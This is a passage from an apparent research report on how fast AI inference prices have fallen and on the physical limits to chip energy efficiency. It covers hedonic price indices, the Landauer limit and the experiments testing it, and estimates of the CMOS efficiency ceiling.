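Economists who compile price statistics estimate much slower declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds two kinds of index from 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models. The matched-model index, which follows each model's price from month to month, fell by 0.07 log points a year, or about 7%, between January 2025 and July 2026. The hedonic index, which adjusts for quality by estimating how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, fell by 0.51 log points a year, or about 40%, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89 log points.

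The matched-model index misses most of the fall because companies rarely cut the price of a model once it is on sale. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price. Du gives a typical sequence from OpenAI: GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens in March 2023, GPT-4 Turbo at $10 that November, GPT-4o at $5 in May 2024 and GPT-4.1 at $2 in April 2025. A buyer who switched each time paid one-fifteenth as much per input token after two years, even if no model became cheaper.

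In Zhu's data the average list price actually rose slightly, by 0.07 log points a year. The quality-adjusted index fell only because the models on sale became more capable:

change in index = change in average log price − (price of capability × change in average capability)

With Zhu's figures, this is +0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51. The result depends on how capability is measured. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could test behaved differently for newer models, which may mean that developers had trained on the questions. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the distances between them. The index then fell by only 0.34 to 0.38 a year on the central estimate. Across all of Zhu's methods, the estimates run from 0.34 to 0.89, or a fall of 29% to 59% a year.

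Half of the decline occurred in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

The first version of Zhu's paper gave a faster fall, 0.73 a year, because it included August 2026, when the source of the prices changed. Zhu has also withdrawn that version's result for the quality-adjusted price of a completed task. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured the number of tokens per task only once, in mid-2026, and Zhu applies those counts to all earlier months. Zhu now concludes that it's impossible to tell from the data whether the price per task rose or fell. The data include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold figure either.

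A 40% fall is a factor of 1.7, still far below 13. Much of the gap arises because Zhu's index averages over every model on sale, including old ones that are poor value, while Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to get a result. That can't explain all of it, because when Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price per token still fell just 1.6-fold a year at one level and 2.3-fold at a higher one. The two studies also cover different periods, performance levels and numbers of tokens per answer, and nobody has yet worked out how much each difference matters.

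Prices seem to have fallen faster for the models people used more. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, the quality-adjusted price fell about 7-fold a year, and about 21-fold when Zhu gave more weight to the models that processed more tokens. The sample is small and comes from a single marketplace.

### Why the best models have become more expensive to run

The cost of running the best model has gone up because record-setting models have tended to be larger and to write much longer chains of reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of achieving a record score on their three benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Only five to seven models set records on each benchmark, so these rates are approximate. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Some of the progress in scores therefore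 came from extra computation. On GPQA Diamond, models on the price-performance frontier improved only about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test constant.

All these trends can occur together, even if companies run every model on the same chips. Suppose the best model of 2025, A, gets 60% of a test's questions right at 10 cents a question. A year later A is still on sale at the same price. A new small model, B, also scores 60% but costs 1 cent a question, and a new large model, C, scores 80% and costs 50 cents. The price of a 60% score has fallen tenfold, while the price of the best available score has risen fivefold. A matched-model index shows no change, because A is the only model on sale in both years. An index that averages over all three models and adjusts for quality would probably show a modest fall.

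How much a buyer pays therefore depends on whether they want last year's performance or this year's best. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the rising cost of running advanced models is a lasting burden because users pay it every time. Epoch AI replied that the cost of any given capability soon falls, so the burden may be temporary. They can both be right if users keep moving to the newest models, since those users would keep facing high costs even as older capabilities get cheaper.

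### What hardware contributes on its own

The ideal way to isolate the effect of hardware would be to track the cost of running the same model, with the same software, on each new generation of chips. Zhu's matched-model index comes closest, since it keeps the model the same. It fell 7% a year, much less than the 30% to 40% yearly gain in computing per dollar. Sellers seem to have kept most of the savings on existing models, or spent them on something else, and to have passed savings on to customers mainly through the prices of new models. Some may also have kept running older models on older chips.

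Hardware's small share of the past fall in prices doesn't limit how much it could cut costs in future. If better chips suddenly let a dollar buy ten times as much inference, the cost of producing a token would fall tenfold, whether chips had supplied 5% or 35% of earlier savings. No such jump has happened since companies began selling access to language models, so past prices don't show how much of the saving would reach buyers.

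These calculations leave out how better chips help developers improve algorithms. Cheaper computing makes it easier to train the large models that developers need before they can distil small ones, and to test new designs. With worse chips, some of what Gundlach and colleagues count as algorithmic efficiency would therefore have come later or not at all, though no study has measured how much.

The price studies are even weaker evidence about energy efficiency. Electricity is such a small part of the cost of running AI chips that halving the energy per operation would lower the cost of a token by only a few percent. Better chips have made AI cheaper mostly by providing more computation per dollar of purchase price. At 30% to 40% a year, that improvement alone would take seven to ten years to produce the 13-fold fall in price that Epoch AI found in a single year.

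## What is the least energy a logical operation can use?

The best AI chips use about 10⁻¹³ joules per low-precision operation. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must release at least a small amount of heat whenever it erases one bit of information. This minimum depends on the temperature but not on the computer's materials or design. Physicists call it the Landauer limit, and most estimates of how far computers could improve start from it.

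### Deriving the limit

Storing a bit requires a physical object with two stable states. The usual picture is a particle in a landscape with two valleys and a hill between them. The left valley stands for 0 and the right for 1. Erasing the bit means putting the particle in the left valley regardless of where it started, so that nobody can tell which value the bit had.

Entropy measures how uncertain a system's state is. If the system is in state i with probability pᵢ, its entropy is

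S = −k Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Before the erasure, 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the entropy is k ln 2. Afterwards only one state is possible and the entropy is zero. The second law of thermodynamics forbids total entropy from falling on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. Therefore Q/T ≥ k ln 2, or

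Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin (27 °C), kT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules and the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Only steps that lose information have this cost. D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, give the general form:

minimum energy = kT ln 2 × (bits of entropy in the input − bits of entropy in the output)

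A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Its output determines its input, so its minimum energy use is zero. A NAND gate takes two bits and outputs 0 only if both are 1. With random inputs, the input has 2 bits of entropy and the output has 0.81, so each use destroys 1.19 bits and releases at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Reversible computers would avoid this limit by using only steps that lose no information.

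The derivation also assumes that the computer reuses its memory. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) shows that a machine supplied with blank memory could record information while releasing almost no heat. But somebody has to prepare the blank memory, so the energy is used outside the machine instead.

### Experimental tests

The heat is so small that nobody tested the principle directly until 2012. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes that first experiment in full. The team held a silica bead, two thousandths of a millimetre across, in water with a laser that switched between two points 10,000 times a second. The bead could rest at either point, which made it a one-bit memory. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser to lower the barrier between the points from more than 8 kT to about 2 kT, pushed the bead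 to one side by moving the water, and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat from the bead's path and the drag of the water.

The bead released less heat when it was pushed more slowly. Extrapolating to an infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT, close to the predicted kT ln 2, or 0.693 kT. The limit applies only to the average, and some single runs released less heat than that or even absorbed heat, because the bead's random motion happened to carry it in the right direction.

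The test was not very precise. Each measurement had an error of about 0.15 kT, and complete erasures succeeded at most 95% of the time. An erasure that succeeds with probability p has a lower limit:

Q ≥ kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

In the slowest runs, the push succeeded about 80% of the time. The limit at that success rate is only 0.19 kT, and the average heat was 0.26 kT. Bérut and colleagues averaged over only the successful runs to compare their results with the limit for complete erasure. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) pointed out in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* that the first test involved only partial erasure, and repeated it with a trap that used electrical feedback to shape the valleys more accurately.

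Dago, Pereda and colleagues (2021), in *Information and thermodynamics*, replaced the bead with a microscopic silicon lever that vibrates 1,270 times a second in air. In 2,000 slow erasures, they measured an average of 0.702 ± 0.006 kT, about 1% from the prediction, and every run ended in the correct state. The lever settles within a few milliseconds, so an erasure lasting 100 milliseconds used only 10% more energy than the limit. Earlier experiments had needed 30 seconds to get close to the limit.

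Other groups have tested the principle with electrical circuits, tiny magnets and single atoms. One circuit experiment also found that moving charge without erasing known information can release much less energy than kT ln 2, according to Michael Frank's *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019).

*Information-thermodynamics link revisited* (2019) reasonably objects that the bead experiments leave out the work needed to change the shape of the valleys, which would be at least several kT. The equipment used far more energy than that. A 15-milliwatt laser running for 40 seconds emits 0.6 joules, about 2 × 10²⁰ times the Landauer limit. The experiments therefore confirm how much heat the memory itself must release, but they don't show that a complete machine, including its controls, could run anywhere near the limit.

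### The cost of reliability

A barrier only kT ln 2 high can't store a bit, because random thermal motion would keep knocking the particle over it. Zhirnov, Cavin and Gammaitoni, in *Minimum Energy of Computing, Fundamental Considerations*, estimate the chance that this happens as

p = e^(−E/kT)

where E is the height of the barrier. At E = kT ln 2 the chance is one half, so reading the bit would be no better than tossing a coin. For an error probability p, the barrier must be kT ln(1/p) high.

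NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. If each transistor has one chance to fail per cycle, the chip has 4.6 × 10²⁷ chances a year. To expect only one error a year, its designers would need energy barriers of ln(4.6 × 10²⁷) ≈ 64 kT, or 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is 92 times the Landauer limit. Making errors a thousand times rarer would take only another 7 kT.

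*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that reliable storage needs an energy barrier of 4 × 10⁻²⁰ to 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The low end seems optimistic because it is only about 10 kT, at which a switch would fail roughly once in 16,000 attempts and the chip would need a lot of extra circuitry to correct the errors. Memory that must keep its contents for ten years without power needs about 50 kT, according to Zhirnov and colleagues.

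A high barrier doesn't have to waste energy. The bead's barrier was more than 8 kT and the lever's was about 10 kT, yet both experiments used less than 1 kT per slow erasure. The researchers changed the barriers slowly enough that the energy spent in one half of the cycle came back in the other. Ordinary chips instead store this energy as electric charge and discharge it quickly, which turns nearly all of it into heat. Zhirnov and colleagues count the barrier energy about three times for each switch, once each to lower the barrier, restore it, and move an electron across. The practical minimum for ordinary chips therefore depends on the height of the barrier and is about a hundred times the Landauer limit or more.

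### The cost of speed

The limit of kT ln 2 applies to an infinitely slow erasure. Pushing something through a fluid creates drag in proportion to its speed, so moving it a fixed distance in half the time wastes twice as much energy. For an erasure that takes time τ, the average energy is about

W = kT (ln 2 + B/τ)

where B depends on the memory and on how skilfully the experimenter moves it. For the 2012 bead, Bérut and colleagues found that B was about 8 seconds. A 40-second erasure would cost 0.9 kT and a 10-second one 1.5 kT, more than twice the limit.

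How small could B be? Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, showed that the lowest possible energy lies between two values:

ln 2 + Var(x)/(2Dτ) ≤ W/kT ≤ ln 2 + 2Var(x)/(Dτ)

Var(x) is the variance of the particle's position, which increases with the distance between the two valleys. D is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how quickly the particle wanders. Var(x)/D is therefore roughly the time the particle would need to wander from one valley to the other by itself. The lower value applies to very fast erasures, which can save energy by pushing the particle just past the dividing line instead of all the way to the bottom of the valley. Moving the particle half as far at half the speed takes a quarter of the energy. The 2012 experiment wasted nearly six times as much energy as the best possible procedure would have, and the 2014 experiment wasted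 about three times as much.

For the bead, Var(x)/D is roughly one second. Erasing the bead's bit in a nanosecond, a couple of clock cycles on a modern chip, would take at least 5 × 10⁸ kT, or 2 × 10⁻¹² joules. That is about 20 times the energy a present chip uses for a whole arithmetic operation. But erasing a much smaller memory, with a drift time of one picosecond, in a nanosecond would take at most 0.002 kT more than the limit. Fast operations can use little energy as long as the parts settle in much less than a clock cycle.

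The formula changes for memories with little friction, such as the silicon lever. Dago and Bellon (2021), in *Dynamics of information erasure and extension of Landauer's bound to fast processes*, found that these memories need extra energy mainly because they heat up. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, trained a neural network to find efficient ways to erase the lever's bit. When the erasure is faster than the lever's settling time, the heat can't escape. Squeezing two valleys into one is then like compressing a gas in an insulated cylinder, and the minimum rises from kT ln 2 to kT, an increase of 44%. The drag term is added to this minimum. For an erasure lasting one vibration of the lever, or 0.9 milliseconds, the paper's theoretical bound is about 2.1 kT, and the measured results for fast erasures were close to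 the bound.

*Reliability and operation cost of underdamped memories during cyclic erasures* (Dago, Ciliberto and Bellon, 2023) suggests that the extra energy needed for speed could explain why today's fast devices use orders of magnitude more energy than the limit. This is only loosely true of ordinary chips. When a circuit charges a wire or transistor from a fixed voltage, it loses half the energy it draws as heat, regardless of the resistance, and loses the other half when the wire or transistor discharges. Slowing the clock doesn't reduce either loss. To reduce them, engineers would have to lower the voltage or change how the circuit is charged.

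### Does cooling the computer help?

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer appears to need less energy. At 4 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, erasing a bit takes at least 3.8 × 10⁻²³ joules, 75 times less than at room temperature. But a refrigerator then has to move that heat to the warm surroundings. Even an ideal refrigerator needs work of

Q × (T_hot − T_cold) / T_cold

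to remove heat Q. Between 4 and 300 kelvin, this is 74 joules of work for each joule of heat. Adding the erasure itself gives

kT_cold ln 2 × (T_hot / T_cold) = kT_hot ln 2

which is exactly the limit at room temperature. Cooling therefore saves nothing, and a real refrigerator makes things worse. One that needs twice the ideal amount of work would nearly double the total. The same cancellation applies to the barriers needed for reliability, because their height is also proportional to temperature. A computer in a naturally cold place such as deep space would need no refrigerator, so its limit really would be lower.

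Cooling could still help chips that use far more energy than the limit. Leakage falls steeply with temperature, which allows a lower voltage, and switching energy depends on the square of the voltage. If engineers could lower the voltage in proportion to the temperature, a chip at 77 kelvin would use about one-fifteenth as much energy per switch as at room temperature. Powering an ideal refrigerator would multiply that energy by 3.9, so the net saving would be about fourfold, and smaller with a real refrigerator.

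### From bits to arithmetic

Comparing the limit with actual chips requires knowing how many bits an arithmetic operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates about 10 for an operation on 8-bit numbers. The operation takes in two numbers and produces one, so it loses 8 bits, and the estimate adds a little for intermediate steps and rounds to 10. At roughly 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, the limit is then 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the present 10¹³.

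That present figure is about right for NVIDIA's B300 with 4-bit numbers. At 8 bits, the H100 reaches only 2.8 × 10¹² FLOP/J, which would make the gap about 7 orders of magnitude. The allowance for intermediate steps is a more important problem, because a multiplier produces dozens of intermediate bits and ordinary chips overwrite all of them.

Ho and colleagues describe a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers. It has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders (which add three bits) and 4 half adders (which add two). With random inputs, each AND gate or full adder destroys 1.19 bits and each half adder destroys 0.5, so the circuit destroys about 30 bits in total.

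That is still too low for an ordinary chip, because the adders are made of smaller gates. A full adder contains five simple gates and a half adder contains two, so the circuit has 16 + 40 + 8 = 64 gates. Each gate stores its output as electric charge and replaces it during the next operation, so the chip erases up to 64 bits per multiplication.

The same circuit can serve as the core of an 8-bit floating-point multiplier. A common 8-bit format has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits. The format doesn't store the first digit, which is always 1, so the chip multiplies 4-bit numbers. Adding the exponents and working out the sign takes about 21 more gates. AI chips then add the product to a running total, which takes at least 160 gates if the total has 32 bits. Including the original circuit, one multiplication and one addition take about 245 gates, or roughly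 120 per operation. A real chip needs more gates for rounding and for lining up the numbers before adding them.

| Count | Erasures per operation | Highest FLOP/J | Orders of magnitude above 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought: input bits minus output bits, plus a little | 10 | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 |
| 4-bit multiplier: bits destroyed by each AND gate and adder | 30 | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 6.1 |
| 4-bit multiplier: every gate's output | 64 | 5.4 × 10¹⁸ | 5.7 |
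| 8-bit floating point: every gate's output, average of multiplying and adding | 120 | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | 5.5 |

Counting gates therefore lowers Forethought's ceiling by about a factor of ten. Forethought's lower count is still possible. D'Ambrosia and colleagues note that comparing only inputs with outputs gives a valid lower bound, since it ignores the intermediate steps. But to reach that bound, a machine would have to undo its intermediate results instead of overwriting them, which is a form of reversible computing. Forethought presents its figure as the limit for computers that are not reversible, so the gate count is more appropriate.

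Reading the model's weights from memory adds little to this minimum. If a chip reads an 8-bit weight, uses it for one multiplication and one addition, and then overwrites it, it erases 8 bits for two operations, or 4 bits per operation. If the chip uses the same weight to serve many users, it erases fewer bits per operation. Memory uses so much energy in present chips because of how engineers move data, not because of the Landauer limit.

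Reliability makes a much bigger difference. If each of the 120 gates dissipates one energy barrier of 64 kT, an operation takes 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. That limits efficiency to about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/J, only 3.5 orders of magnitude above present chips. This excludes the energy used by wires. Zhirnov and colleagues estimate that sending one bit along a one-centimetre wire takes at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules, about three times as much as the operation itself.

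### Why do published estimates of the gap differ so widely?

Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) report in *Photons = Tokens* that AI hardware is 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. They compare the roughly 1.8 joules a language model uses per token with the minimum energy needed to erase 12 bits, their working estimate of the information in one token. That minimum is 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, so the ratio is about 5 × 10¹⁹.

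Most of that gap comes from the number of operations a model performs per token, which a better chip can't reduce. Litowitz and colleagues assume about 10¹² operations per token. At 1.8 joules per token, each operation uses 1.8 × 10⁻¹² joules, which is 7.8 orders of magnitude above Forethought's minimum of 10 erasures. The remaining 11.9 orders arise because the model uses all those operations to choose a token that contains only 12 bits of information.

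A third figure, nine orders of magnitude, comes from *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (De, 2026), which proposes generating images with an analogue device driven by thermal noise. The paper doesn't derive this figure. Its energy estimate for one step is 8 × 10⁻³ joules on an NVIDIA A100 and 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules on the proposed device, a ratio of about 2 × 10¹³. The estimate for the device includes roughly kT for each part at each moment of the simulation but no arithmetic, so neither ratio is comparable with a limit on FLOP/J.

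In Zhirnov and colleagues' comparison, a single transistor from 2011 used about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules to switch, about 10,000 times the limit for a single erasure. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that modern logic gates use 1,000 to 1 million times the limit.

| Estimate | Task counted | Minimum energy | Energy used | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhirnov and colleagues | One transistor switching | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ J | 4 |
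| Gate count above | One operation, every gate | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ J | 10⁻¹³ J | 5.5 |
| Forethought | One operation, 10 bits | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹³ J | 6.5 |
| De | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 9 |
| Litowitz and colleagues | One token, 12 bits | 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 1.8 J | 19.7 |

Estimates of how much better chips could make inference should use the minimum energy per operation, because the model's design fixes the number of operations and the chip determines the energy each one takes. Reducing the number of operations is algorithmic efficiency, which already accounts for much of the past fall in AI prices. Treating the gap of 20 orders of magnitude as the room left for hardware, then adding future gains from algorithms, would count the same savings twice. Also, no one knows how to choose a good token with only a dozen erasures.

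Of the per-operation counts, the gate-level count fits ordinary chips best. By that count, the best present chips use about 5.5 orders of magnitude more energy than the Landauer limit. The gap is 3.5 orders if chips keep wasting the energy of their barriers. Both gaps are larger in actual use. Litowitz and colleagues' figures imply 1.8 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation, which is 18 times what the best chips need at full speed, partly because chips spend so much of their time waiting for memory.

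## How much further can ordinary silicon chips improve?

Nearly all computer chips use a transistor technology called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor). These chips turn almost all of each signal's energy into heat, so they can't get close to the Landauer limit. Estimates of the highest energy efficiency that CMOS chips could reach (here called the CMOS ceiling) differ widely. One estimate is more than a hundred times the efficiency of present chips, another is about ten times, and a third is below what some chips already achieve.

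### A formula for the ceiling

The first and most detailed of these estimates comes from Ho and colleagues, who divide the energy of an operation between the transistors and the wires that connect them:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

For each quantity, they chose the lowest and highest values that seemed possible in a 4-bit chip designed only for efficiency. The midpoints below are geometric, so each is the same factor away from both ends of its range.

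| Quantity | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
| Transistors switched per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ F |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.245 V |

At the midpoints, the transistors use 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The total is about 10⁻¹⁶ joules, or 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J.

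The number of switches comes from the 4-bit multiplier described above, which needs roughly 300 transistors. In a typical chip only about a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, which gives the lower figure of 30. The upper figure assumes that every transistor switches in each cycle, and that there are ten times as many transistors because real chips also need circuits for control and error checking.

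The wire figures are more speculative. A wire's capacitance per metre hardly changes as chips shrink, whereas a transistor's capacitance falls, so wires have come to use most of the energy in complex circuits (IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine, 2015). Ho and colleagues found no improvement in wire capacitance in industry reports from 2007 to 2022. Better insulation could reduce it by a factor of four at most, yet the bottom of their range is a tenth of today's value. They also assume that each wire stays about five times as long as the spacing between transistors. That spacing is now 48 nanometres, and the industry's roadmap projects a fall to only 38 by 2037, but Ho and colleagues assume 2.5 for the bottom of their range.

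The paper's main estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, about half the result at the midpoints. Ho and colleagues got it by drawing a random value from each range, calculating the result, repeating this many times and taking the geometric mean. The mean is lower than the midpoint result because errors in the transistor and wire terms don't cancel. If either term is ten times higher than its midpoint and the other is ten times lower, the total energy is still about five times higher. The simulation also allowed for unknown links between the wire capacitance, wire length and voltage, which spread the results further. One standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction.

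Ho and colleagues converted the result to 16-bit precision by assuming that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, as the size of a multiplier does. Operations on numbers four times as long then need 16 times the energy, which lowers the ceiling to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J.

### How far are present chips from the ceiling?

When the paper appeared in 2023, the best chip for comparison was the H100, whose energy efficiency was about 1/200 of the 16-bit ceiling. According to Zheng and colleagues, the B200 uses 0.44 joules per trillion 16-bit operations. That is 2.3 × 10¹² FLOP/J, or about 1/130 of the ceiling. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200 at 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second.

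NVIDIA rates Rubin, its newest chip, at 35,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits and 4,000 trillion at 16 bits, without sparsity. The chip's power rating has risen from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*.

| | 16-bit FLOP/J | Below the ceiling | 4-bit FLOP/J | Below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
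| B200 (1.0 kW) | 2.3 × 10¹² | 130× | 9.0 × 10¹² | 520× |
| Rubin (2.3 kW) | 1.7 × 10¹² | 170× | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 310× |
| Rubin, whole data centre (2.5 kW per chip) | 1.6 × 10¹² | 180× | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 340× |

The last row is probably too optimistic. It leaves only 0.2 kilowatts per chip for processors, networking and cooling, so NVIDIA seems to count the chips' full speed while assuming that they run below their maximum power.

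Rubin is less efficient than the B200 at 16 bits because NVIDIA devoted more of the chip to 4-bit arithmetic. At 4 bits, efficiency improved 1.7× in about two years, or 1.3× a year, which matches the longer trend.

The gap is larger at 4 bits because real chips don't follow the square law, under which going from 16 bits to 4 would make them sixteen times as efficient. The B200 becomes only four times as efficient, and Rubin about nine times. Besides multiplying numbers, a chip uses energy to move and add them, and this energy grows roughly in proportion to their length. If the energy for the whole operation scaled that way, the 16-bit ceiling would be 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, and the B200 would be about 520 times below the ceiling at both precisions.

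If energy efficiency keeps improving by 1.34× a year, the recent rate for leading supercomputers, a 130-fold gap will close in about 17 years. It would take 11 years if the ceiling were one standard deviation lower and 22 if it were one standard deviation higher. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a slightly faster trend, which would close the 130-fold gap in 14 years. These are probably underestimates, because progress will likely slow as chips approach a physical limit. NVIDIA's 16-bit efficiency figures have already stopped improving.

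### How low can the voltage go?

A gain of this size would have to come from fewer switches per operation, less energy per switch, or both. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per cycle. If a tenth of them switch and each charges about 240 nanometres of wire to roughly one volt, an operation takes about 15,000 switches at 48 attojoules each (an attojoule, aJ, is 10⁻¹⁸ joules). The total is about 0.7 picojoules, which matches the chip's measured energy use per operation.

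At the midpoints of Ho and colleagues' ranges, the same operation would take 4,800 switches at 0.36 aJ each. That reduces the number of switches by a factor of three and the energy per switch by a factor of about 130. Most of the reduction in energy per switch comes from lowering the voltage from 1 volt to 0.245 volts, which cuts the energy in the wires 17-fold, compared with 5-fold for shorter wires and 3-fold for lower capacitance.

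Real supply voltages are now about 0.7 volts and have fallen very little since the end of Dennard scaling. In theory they could fall much further. Swanson and Meindl derived the lowest voltage at which a circuit can still tell a 0 from a 1:

V_min = 2V_T × ln(1 + S ÷ (V_T ln 10))

V_T is kT divided by the charge of an electron, or 26 millivolts at room temperature. S is the change in voltage needed to change a transistor's current tenfold, which is at least 60 millivolts. With these values, the formula gives 36 millivolts. (Ho and colleagues print the formula without its first logarithm, but their answer is correct.) At that voltage, a transistor carries only four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues argue that correcting the resulting errors would use up the energy saved.

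Energy per operation reaches its minimum at a higher voltage than this. Lowering the voltage reduces switching energy but also slows the circuit, and the slowdown is exponential below the transistors' turn-on voltage. Each operation eventually takes so long that leakage current wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves. In calculations that Ho and colleagues cite, this happens at about 0.2 volts for a 16-bit multiplier. Another analysis puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, made up of 0.2 to control leakage and 0.3 to supply enough current.

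Ho and colleagues' formula leaves out leakage. If each of the H100's 80 billion transistors leaked as much as an older, flat transistor, the chip would lose 520 watts, most of its 700-watt budget. Newer transistors, in which the gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon, can leak so little that the chip would lose only 0.01 watts. But low leakage requires a high turn-on voltage, which would make the transistors very slow at 0.245 volts. The paper mostly treats leakage and supply voltage as separate questions, and leaves a fuller treatment of leakage at low voltages to future work.

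Making chips slower to save energy is also uneconomical at present prices. Electricity is about 6% of the cost of running a Rubin chip. A version that used 90% less energy per operation but ran at half the speed would nearly double the cost per operation, because the buyer would need twice as many chips for the same work.

### Why are other estimates lower?

Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, argue that conventional CMOS can improve only about tenfold before reaching its limit. They expect a factor of two from the improvements on the industry's roadmap, and perhaps another factor of four before random thermal motion starts to disturb the signals. Michael Frank was working on low-energy computing at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, at the time.

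A typical logic signal will use about 200 aJ by about 2030, according to that roadmap. Another fourfold cut would leave 50 aJ, compared with the 0.36 aJ per switch that Ho and colleagues calculated. These figures aren't quite comparable, because one signal can switch several transistors. But even if a signal switched ten, each would use 5 aJ, about 14 times Ho and colleagues' figure.

The main disagreement is about overhead, the energy a logic signal uses beyond what the transistors' channels need. Channels are the thin strips of silicon that carry a transistor's current, and thermal noise becomes a problem there first. Frank and Edwards estimate that a complete logic signal uses 30 to 40 times as much energy as the channels alone, because it also has to charge wires and stray capacitance and drive several other gates. They assume this overhead will remain, so they expect improvement to stop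 when the channels reach the noise limit. In Ho and colleagues' model, the overhead almost disappears, and each wire uses about as little energy as the transistor it serves. Removing a 35-fold overhead would increase Frank and Edwards' estimated gain from eightfold to 280-fold.

More recent work at Sandia suggests that removing all of it would be very hard. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) calculates that one of today's best transistors uses 30 to 50 aJ per switch. It puts the minimum for reliable digital logic at about 100 kT, or 0.4 aJ. Ho and colleagues' midpoint of 0.36 aJ is slightly lower even though it includes the wire, so reaching it would require almost perfect devices.

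Frank and Edwards' tenfold limit applies only to the energy of each signal, but a chip can also save energy by using fewer signals. They compare ASCI Red, the leading supercomputer of 1997, with Frontier, the leader in 2022. Efficiency rose about 42,000-fold, with a factor of 200 coming from better devices and 208 from better design. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 has about ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier needs. If designers could eliminate that excess and also achieve the tenfold device gain, the total gain would be 100-fold, close to the 130-fold gap for the B200. At fixed precision, a remaining gain of between 10-fold and 100-fold seems more likely than one of several hundred-fold.

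Heat will limit chips well before then. In the roadmap, operations per square centimetre rise about 15-fold between 2022 and 2037, while efficiency only doubles. A chip the size of a 700-watt GPU would produce about 5,600 watts of heat. To keep heat at today's level, engineers would have to slow the clock about sevenfold.

The lowest estimate comes from the 2026 review by Katti and colleagues, which puts the energy floor for CMOS at around 100 femtojoules (fJ) per operation, or 10¹³ FLOP/J (1 fJ is 1,000 aJ). Some chips already use less than this for 4-bit operations. NVIDIA's GB300 is rated at 15,000 trillion of them a second on 1.4 kilowatts (TweakTown, *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, 2025), which is 93 fJ each, and Rubin uses 66 fJ. The B200 is slightly above the estimated floor, at 111 fJ.

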